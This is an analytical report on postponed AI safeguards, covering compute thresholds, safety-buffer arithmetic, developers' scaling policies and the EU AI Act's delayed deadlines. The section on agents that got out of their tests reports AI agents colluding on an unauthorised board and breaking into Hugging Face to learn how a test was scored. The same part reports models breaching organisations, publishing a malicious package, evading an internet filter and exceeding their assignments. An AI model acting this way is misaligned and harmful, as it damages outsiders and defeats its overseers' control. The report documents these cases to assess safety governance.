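Such an assessment is also slow. If abilities double every four months, they grow by more than half during an 11-week visit, before anyone starts work on a safeguard.

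### Counting operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the number of operations in a training run to the distance a car travels, which depends on both speed and time. For instance, 30,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second need about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A developer can also estimate the number of training operations from the model's design. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) per token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or roughly 10^26.

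Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere have used compute thresholds because they are objective and an inspector can check them against records afterwards. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. The greatest advantage for a postponed safeguard is timing, because a developer knows the planned compute before training begins but can test a model only after training has produced one. If training takes three months, a compute threshold gives at least three months more warning than a test of the finished model.

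A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that requires the threshold amount today will require a third of it next year, so a model could reach that capability without crossing the threshold.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
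| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A law that applies from 10^26 operations would cover a model trained with that much compute but miss an equally capable one trained with less a year later. Legislators could allow for this by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute that makes a model dangerous today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, that margin would last about two years and one month.

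They could instead lower the threshold every year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, and the law would begin to cover the universities and small firms it was supposed to exempt. Or they could count "effective compute", as Anthropic did in its first policy, but then someone has to estimate how much the methods have improved, and the number is no longer easy to verify.

Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they do better with more computing power at that stage. When AISI raises its limit from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, the same model can use 40 times as many with no change in its training compute. A little further training can matter too. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, which no model had done before.

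A developer can speed up without increasing the size of its training runs any faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's skill for much less compute. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 tried to address part of this problem by covering models adapted from larger ones, but only if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

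Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter that leads to further scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. Models above the threshold should get thorough tests, but models below it may still be dangerous, and this becomes more likely each year the threshold stays the same.

### Security takes longest

Security for model weights is the clearest example of a safeguard that a developer can't install on the day it needs it. Many companies follow a ranking of security levels by RAND, a research organisation. Painter describes the lower levels as roughly normal commercial practice. The third level should keep out hacking groups without government backing, and the higher levels are meant to stop states. Experts disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state out or only delay it.

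Painter gives no estimate of how long it would take to build protection against states. Some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and someone at such a firm told him that meeting even less demanding requirements might mean stopping all other work and putting the whole team on security.

The strongest security is usually tied to the threshold for automated AI research. Painter thinks this is justified because, once AI systems improve themselves, nobody can confidently rule out other capabilities. This threshold is also one of the hardest to measure, as the disagreement over Anthropic shows. The strongest security, which needs the earliest start, may therefore depend on one of the least reliable triggers.

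Even so, Painter has seen such pledges lead companies to hire more security staff, because their leaders realise that inadequate security could one day delay a model. A company that hires early shortens its lead time, even while it postpones the safeguard.

### How large the buffer has to be

Let B be the number of months from the moment a model passes the trigger until the safeguard works. It includes the wait for the next test, the time to interpret the results and the time to build. If the hazard rate doubles every d months, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

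2^(B/d).

If B is 12 months and the hazard rate doubles every four months, it doubles three times and ends up eight times as high.

| Detection plus building | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 24 months | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 months | 512 | 23 | 8 |

The safety buffer has to be large enough that the trigger goes off by the time the hazard rate reaches h* / 2^(B/d), where h* is the highest rate a developer will accept without the safeguard, B is the delay and d is the hazard rate's doubling time. In the earlier example h* was 0.7 percent a year, so with a 12-month delay and a four-month doubling time, work has to begin by the time the hazard rate reaches about 0.09 percent a year.

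Nobody can measure a hazard rate that small, so in practice the developer sets the buffer in terms of ability or compute, based on how fast that measure grows. Anthropic's buffer, for example, is sixfold. At Amodei's growth rate, compute doubles every four months, so the next test, due after a fourfold increase, could be eight months away. If the company then takes nine months to build a filter, compute grows 19-fold over the 17 months, and a sixfold buffer is much too small unless the company pauses. With monthly tests, the delay falls to ten months and compute grows 5.7-fold, so the same buffer is just enough.

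Measurement error makes the buffer larger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, time horizons double every four months, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. The trigger for building it should then be 5 hours. But if the true time horizon could be 2.3 times the estimate, as with Claude Opus 4.5, the trigger has to be divided by 2.3, to about 130 minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had already reached 214 minutes. On these figures, the developer should have started building the safeguard over a year ago.

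Progress may also speed up while the developer builds the safeguards. If the doubling time falls from four months to two halfway through a 12-month delay, total growth is about 23-fold instead of eightfold.

Danger may not grow at the same steady rate as the published measures of ability, though all this assumes it does. Suppose an attack has five steps and fails if any of them fails. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about 3 percent of attacks, and one that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 33 percent. The second model is 1.6 times as reliable on each step but completes more than ten times as many attacks. If a model can't do one of the steps at all, the danger stays near zero however much the model improves on the others, then jumps when it learns to do that step.

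The hazard rate also depends on what people do. It can jump on the day a thief copies the weights, even if the model hasn't changed, and it can fall as defenders repair their software. AISI mostly tests models against undefended systems, and it cautions that its results don't show how models would perform against defended ones.

Some critics object that a buffer only moves the difficult decision earlier. If a company's researchers see a 10 percent chance that the next round of training will set off the trigger, they still have to decide whether to start work on the safeguard. Defenders of buffers reply that more sensitive tests can make a company very likely to see the early signs. That is plausible for many skills, but more sensitive tests also raise more false alarms.

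Acting on a false alarm can cost less than acting late. In the earlier example, a $100 million safeguard halves the probability of a $10 billion harm, and waiting saves roughly $35 million a year. If the hazard rate doubles every four months, a developer that buys the safeguard a year after the rate reaches 0.7 percent saves $35 million but adds about $118 million in expected damage, a net loss of $83 million. One that buys it a year too early spends an extra $35 million and prevents about $15 million in expected damage, a net loss of $20 million. If the hazard rate doubles only once a year, the losses are about $15 million for buying late and $10 million for buying early, so the date matters much less.

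## What developers did when thresholds came near

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to decide whether to act before they knew that a model was dangerous or wait until they knew. The table compares seven cases on four questions. Most of the answers are based on the companies' own statements.

| Case | Did the trigger go off? | Was the safeguard ready? | Did the promise change? | Did harm come first? |
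|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, level 3 protections, May 2025 | Unclear; the company acted as a precaution | Yes | Yes, the security standard became narrower that month | None known |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Unclear; precaution | Yes | No | None known |
| OpenAI, High in cyber, February 2026 | Unclear; precaution | Yes | No | None known |
| Anthropic, automation of junior research, February 2026 | No, but with growing doubt | A risk report, written voluntarily | Yes, the threshold disappeared two weeks later | None known |
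| Anthropic, Claude Mythos, February to June 2026 | There was no cyber threshold | Restricted access | Yes, the policy had stopped mentioning cyber operations | Breaches during tests, from April |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, after several pauses | OpenAI was rewriting its framework | Yes, an attack in July |
| Anthropic, doubled pace of AI progress, November 2026 | Yes, based on forecasts | Partly | Yes, the wording had changed since February | None known |

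### Safeguards that arrived in time

Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model could guide a novice to a weapon. In its post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic places its models in a "zone of ambiguity" because they pass most of the quick biological tests, but passing them alone doesn't prove the models are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such trials end.

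The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. Anthropic was already building them when it published an outline of them in October 2024, so the work took at least seven months. Anthropic says the cost to the company was reasonable.

Anthropic had scaled back its promises around this safeguard in the meantime. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it could not predict with confidence how large a buffer its models needed. It also doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter interval had made its teams rush. It admitted that one round of tests had been three days late and that the tests in one area were never designed to establish the buffer. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level before training models at the current one.

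On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated level 3, Anthropic stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Its reason, repeated in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the feared weapons scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. This is fair for a thief who keeps the weights, but a thief who published them would also give many people an unguarded model. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was correcting a badly drawn standard or lowering the standard to match the security it had ready.

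OpenAI took the same precautionary approach twice. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology. The system card, the safety document released with it, said OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model would meaningfully help a novice. In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In all three cases, the developer could not rule out the danger, so it treated the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This rule is stricter than Amazon's, which applies only once tests demonstrate a crossing.

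### A threshold that disappeared

AI research proved harder to handle this way. Anthropic's older policy set a threshold at a model that could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to publish an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

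On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that only the higher of the two research thresholds remains, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case at either level. It does promise a risk report every three to six months, which may contain much of the same analysis and doesn't depend on anyone declaring that a threshold has been crossed. A fixed schedule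 may work better for a threshold this hard to measure. But Anthropic isn't obliged to stop if it concludes in a report that a risk is unacceptable.

### The old and new terms for a pause

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

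The promise always had an exception, which originally covered only an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the second version, where Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 promises a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
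- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protection is as good.

"Highly capable" refers to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic has not promised to delay if even one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, though version 3.1 states that it remains free to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

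The company kept its existing protections but dropped its promise of stronger ones, above all security that could stop a state from stealing the weights. It now only recommends that security for the whole industry. It gives three reasons: ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It cites RAND's judgment that the highest level of security is currently impossible. The company could have kept the policy's old form by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

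Its main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the most careless developers would then set the pace. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, 6 in all. If the most careful one pauses, its 2 points disappear, so the total rises only if each rival's risk goes from 2 points to more than 3. The careful developer's presence would therefore have to be keeping its rivals' risk from rising by more than half. It might, if rivals copy its safeguards or governments listen to it. But a pause could also lower the rivals' risk. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act.

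They nevertheless ended up fairly positive about the new policy. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. They worry that other companies will drop their own pause promises without adopting the new reports.

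### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments for years, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he acknowledges that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself, although the policy always allowed revisions. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had encouraged this impression. The commenter said that in almost every conversation, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said to hold the company to it.

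*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, also asks whether Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to promises it later withdrew. That seems the right test, because even if a company changes its policy by the published procedure, people may have taken a job there or argued against a law because they expected the company to stop as promised. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

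The timing of the change supports both Anthropic's defenders and its critics. Version 3.0 says that the situation Anthropic feared, in which it pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore changed the promise before having to keep it, which is more open than inventing an excuse at the last moment. But it made the change just as it was losing the ability to rule out that its models had reached the junior research threshold.

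A later revision, version 3.2 in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, on May 26, reworded the threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic said the new wording would track the danger better. Two weeks later, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

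Anthropic had little to gain from this, although it looks convenient, because crossing the threshold would not have required the company to halt anything. Under version 3.0, it planned to respond to a crossing by extending its level 3 protections to more uses and advising policymakers.

### Claude Mythos and a danger without a threshold

No written threshold required Anthropic's largest sacrifice, which was to keep Claude Mythos from general release between February and June 2026. During that time, selected organisations used a preview version, which proved exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's policy had never included a formal threshold for cyberattacks. Older versions listed them as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 removed that listing.

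Amodei later wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei also cited the delay when answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had listed ways Anthropic seemed to be racing. thezvi accepts that such decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations left the company little choice in several of them.

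The case reflects well on Anthropic's judgment but shows a weakness in its list of thresholds, since a company less worried about cyberattacks could have followed the same text and released the model in February.

### Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and it stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The version they received refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full cyber abilities.

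OpenAI's Critical rating is the clearest example of a developer announcing that a model had reached a dangerous threshold and attaching consequences to it. Outsiders could not check whether the safeguards met the promised standard, because the framework had never described the security required for Critical models. Safeguards are also required during development at that level, but OpenAI confirmed the rating only when the model was nearly ready for release. The stricter controls introduced in August came earlier, but still late in development.

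OpenAI went from its first High rating in cyber to Critical in about seven months. At that pace, a developer that starts work on the next level's safeguards when it declares the current level would be late with any that take longer than seven months. Anthropic's classifiers alone took at least that long.

### Agents that got out of their tests

From July 11 to 13, before OpenAI announced the Critical rating, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face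 disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The Anadolu Agency identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems.

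OpenAI had been using its High cyber rating since February, but did not raise the possibility of a Critical rating until 25 days after the attack ended. The safeguards for High mainly defend against outsiders who abuse or steal a model. Anthropic had no cyber rating, and its level 3 protections concern chemical and biological weapons. Keeping Mythos from the public could not prevent accidents in the company's own tests.

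The companies' low estimates of catastrophic risk may have been right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Three breaches and a package on 15 systems are far from a catastrophe, but they show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases or steals it, so a safeguard against this danger has to work before the first test. The first section's schedule of five dates left this danger out.

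The companies also disagreed with critics about the cause. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the faulty configuration best explained the incidents, and that they were not evidence that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later walked back this claim. The cause matters for deferral because a company can respond to a configuration error by adopting better test procedures within weeks, but if the models tend to break rules whenever that helps them score well, the remedy is alignment research with no known completion date.

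### A threshold met on a forecast

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its one remaining threshold for AI research. Version 3.1 had changed the wording since February to make clear that the threshold meant doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update.

As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold now applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Counting expected doublings brings the trigger forward, but the other two conditions can delay it.

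The August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated from the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97, which is 1.5 percent below two, but nobody can measure the acceleration that precisely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and revised its prospectus almost weekly. In the October 26 version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that the model had not met the threshold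 by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Using a forecast is a sensible way to address late detection, but outsiders can't examine the forecast. Anthropic had METR withhold its predictions for future models, and the prospectus doesn't identify the models it refers to or give their expected dates.

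Anthropic did some of the promised work early. It had launched its experimental security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6, almost three months ahead of its target, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, having compared the system's results with those of outside bounty hunters. The plan also includes logging and analysing all critical AI development and systematically testing the models' alignment. Painter considered security that could stop a state justified at this threshold, but it remains a recommendation to the industry, and the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down.

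### What actually stopped the work

Both companies halted or withheld something in 2026, in one case for months.

| When | What the company held back | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | The model's cyber skills, with no written threshold |
| August | OpenAI: some work on Astra, two weeks of training for release, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack and a possible Critical rating |
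| August | Anthropic: cyber tests by outside firms and its riskier training exercises, for several weeks | The breaches during tests |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents that got around restrictions |
| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic: training of its next model and general release of new advanced models | A higher standard that the company set itself |

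Only OpenAI's August measures had a clear link to a written threshold, and they also followed an attack. The September pause followed an incident too, but accounts differ on which. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), connects it to an agent that evaded an internet filter on September 20 and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connects it to earlier incidents in the summer. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the value of testing. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments, and OpenAI withheld it before public release.

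Anthropic's November pause had no trigger, and the company says no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to his September essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin training its next model in January instead of November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

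Anthropic is using the delay of its next model to move more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. A lot of security work had apparently been waiting, although many of the problems may have been minor.

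WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He said the delay would last longer if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January.

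Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed training by more than a month, so the decision predated the announcement. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger believes the delay was real. But Anthropic kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It alone decides when it is satisfied. It has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

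The pause did not obviously hurt business either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though funds also had to buy them that day because the company was joining a stock index. A long delay that investors oppose would be a harder test. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

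### Two readings of a short record

A favourable reading is that developers did more than they had promised, because they installed safeguards before anyone had proved a danger, withheld profitable models and reported their own failures. An unfavourable reading is that they kept the promises that demanded little of them, rewrote the one that demanded a lot, and mostly stopped work only after something had gone wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi goes further and argues that even the best practice Anthropic is trying to spread is badly inadequate for the systems it is racing to build.

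The three precautionary activations can't settle this. Even if they were independent, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, which would produce that result about 5 percent of the time. How a company treats affordable safeguards is also weak evidence of how it will treat expensive ones.

In a hypothetical example, an observer at first thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic. A committed developer always installs an affordable safeguard and has a 20 percent chance of dropping a promise that is expensive to keep. An opportunistic developer has a 90 percent chance of installing the affordable safeguard and a 90 percent chance of dropping the expensive promise. If the developer installs three affordable safeguards on time, the probability that it is committed rises from 50 to only 58 percent. If it then drops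 one expensive promise, the probability falls to 23 percent.

Defenders of Anthropic would dispute the 20 percent, because a committed developer might well drop a promise to pause that its rivals would not match. If the chance of that is 80 percent instead, the observer ends at 55 percent, close to where they began. The dropped promise is therefore strong evidence only for people who already reject Anthropic's argument about competition.

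The Mythos delay is stronger evidence of commitment, because it was expensive and nothing required it. If a committed developer would delay half the time and an opportunistic one a tenth of the time, the delay raises an observer's estimate of the probability that the developer is committed from 23 to 60 percent. The increase is smaller if the company had other reasons to wait, as thezvi suspects it sometimes did.

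Almost all of this evidence comes through the companies. METR is the main exception, but it depends on Anthropic for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because the review was published. "None known" in the first table is also weak evidence of safety, since someone who got weapons advice from a model would have no reason to report it.

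The record also covers only the two developers with the highest framework scores. It can't show how a company with vaguer promises behaves near a threshold, because such a company may never announce that it is near one. It also can't show what Anthropic and OpenAI would have done without their pledges. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the classifiers. That is plausible, since the policy made the classifiers a condition of release, but a company selling a model to millions of people would also have commercial and legal reasons to keep it from giving weapons advice.

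## Laws with postponed dates

Companies rarely publish how much they save by adding a safeguard later. Governments publish such estimates more often, because they have to defend a postponed law in public. They put a monetary value on the savings from delay, but much less often on the harm to the people the law was meant to protect.

### The European Union moves its deadline

The EU's AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the rest concerns "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system must control the quality of its data, document how the system works, allow people to oversee it and make it robust. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, and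 on August 2, 2027 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing both dates. The standards that turn the Act's general requirements into technical instructions were late, and many member states had missed an August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. A company can comply without the standards, but if it follows them, the authorities presume that it complies. In some cases, following them also lets the company assess its own system instead of paying an outside body.

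The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission decided that the support was adequate, companies would have had six months to comply for systems used in sensitive decisions and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Without that decision, the duties would still have started on December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second, whereas a plain automatability trigger has no final date.

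Because of the final date, the trigger would have mattered only if the support arrived early. For systems used in sensitive decisions, the Commission would have had to declare it adequate before June 2, 2027, or the final date would have come first. Companies also send experts to the committees that write the standards, and because finishing early would have brought the duties forward, anyone who wanted more time had a reason to work slowly.

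*European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, notes that the longest delay would be 16 months but warns that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. Legislators apparently shared this concern. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps both final dates but drops the trigger, citing legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays. It asks the Commission to have the support ready "in due time", but the duties start on the fixed dates whether or not that support is ready.

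The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to Cooley, a law firm. By then, companies that had prepared for August had spent money they would have saved if they had taken the risk of waiting for a postponement.

Companies may now expect another postponement. Suppose preparing in good time costs a company 100. Waiting costs it 150 if the date holds, because it has to rush, and 75 if the date moves again and the standards arrive. Waiting is cheaper on average if the company thinks a second postponement is more than two thirds likely. If most companies reason this way, they will be relying on the government to change its mind, like the residents of the flood plain, and legislators will again face an unprepared industry in 2027, with the same reason to postpone as before.

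### Systems that escape the new dates

For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. If a company lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it may keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched for private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

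Each month of postponement increases the number of exempt systems. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then leave their systems unchanged, even if a redesign would make them safer. Many companies update their software so often that they may soon lose the exemption, but a company that wants to keep it can update less.

The Commission had proposed giving generative AI systems already on the market six more months to mark their output as artificial, but legislators allowed only four. The adopted law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on December 2, 2026. Legislators could act within months when the harm was already visible and a ban needed no technical standard.

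### How the Commission calculated the saving

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that postponing the high-risk duties saves between €68 million and €204 million a year. It bases this on an earlier estimate that providers of high-risk systems would spend at most €100 to €500 million a year on compliance and about €100 million on having it verified. Those figures assumed that standards would be available.

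To find out how much more companies would spend without standards, the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to meet some of the Act's requirements early. It used an average increase of 34 percent but did not show the calculation. The following assumptions reproduce the figure.

| Expected increase in costs | Share of answers | Increase assumed | Contribution to the average |
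|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| 50 to 80% | 13.33% | 65% | 8.7 points |
| 20 to 50% | 26.67% | 35% | 9.3 points |
| No figure given | 40% | 0% | 0 points |
| Average | | | 34% |

The official saving comes from applying the 34 percent to a total of €200 to €600 million. For a company that would spend €10,000 on compliance with standards, the 34 percent is an extra €3,400.

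This is a weak basis for a figure that the Commission used to justify changing a law. The survey had 44 responses, and not everyone answered every question. The percentages in the table are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered this one, so either 9 or 18 of them gave a figure. They were estimating the cost of rules that did not yet apply, and many stood to gain from a delay. But the average counts companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase, which lowers it. Without them it would be about 57 percent, and the saving would be between €113 million and €340 million a year.

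The Commission also left out much of what companies save. It counted only the extra cost of complying before the standards were ready, but during a postponement companies don't have to comply at all. On the same figures, they avoid at most €268 million to €804 million for each year of delay, minus whatever they spend on compliance anyway.

The larger totals in the public debate include savings from other measures. The Commission expected its whole AI proposal to save €297 to €433 million a year. About €223 million of the lower figure came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Parliament and the Council kept a milder version of that duty, so part of this saving will not be made. The saving of up to €5 billion by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) is for a whole package of digital laws.

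### The protection that nobody priced

The Commission didn't put a value on the protection that people lose during the delay. In its staff document, it acknowledges that the postponement could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, such as protection against discrimination, but considers this proportionate because starting on time might be extremely costly or not feasible. In the proposal itself, the Commission expects no change in the Act's effect on rights, since the same systems will have to meet the same requirements. That is true once the duties begin, but the proposal doesn't account for anyone harmed before then.

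The Commission published no full impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But it could have compared a delay of 16 months with one of 8, or a trigger with a fixed date, the two options Parliament and the Council later chose between. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a European Parliament committee, distinguishes the parts of the package that simplify administration from those that more substantially change the safeguards. A company can fill in fewer forms and still protect people as well as before, but it may protect them less well if it no longer has to check a hiring system for bias.

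Nobody has estimated how many wrongful refusals of jobs and loans the postponed rules would prevent, which an official estimate would have had to find out. A rough calculation shows how many would make the delay lose more than it saves. If each refusal costs the person €5,000, the break-even point is between 13,600 and 40,800 extra refusals a year, based on the Commission's figures. If companies save the full cost of compliance, it could be as high as about 161,000, or roughly one for every 2,800 of the EU's 450 million or so inhabitants.

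The protection lost by delaying the rules might be small at first, because nobody can enforce them in a country that has not appointed an authority, and a company without standards may carry out the required checks badly. The Commission's estimate leaves out this loss, but it also leaves out one of the main advantages of waiting. If the rules applied before enough assessment bodies were approved, a company might be unable to sell a useful product, even a safe one.

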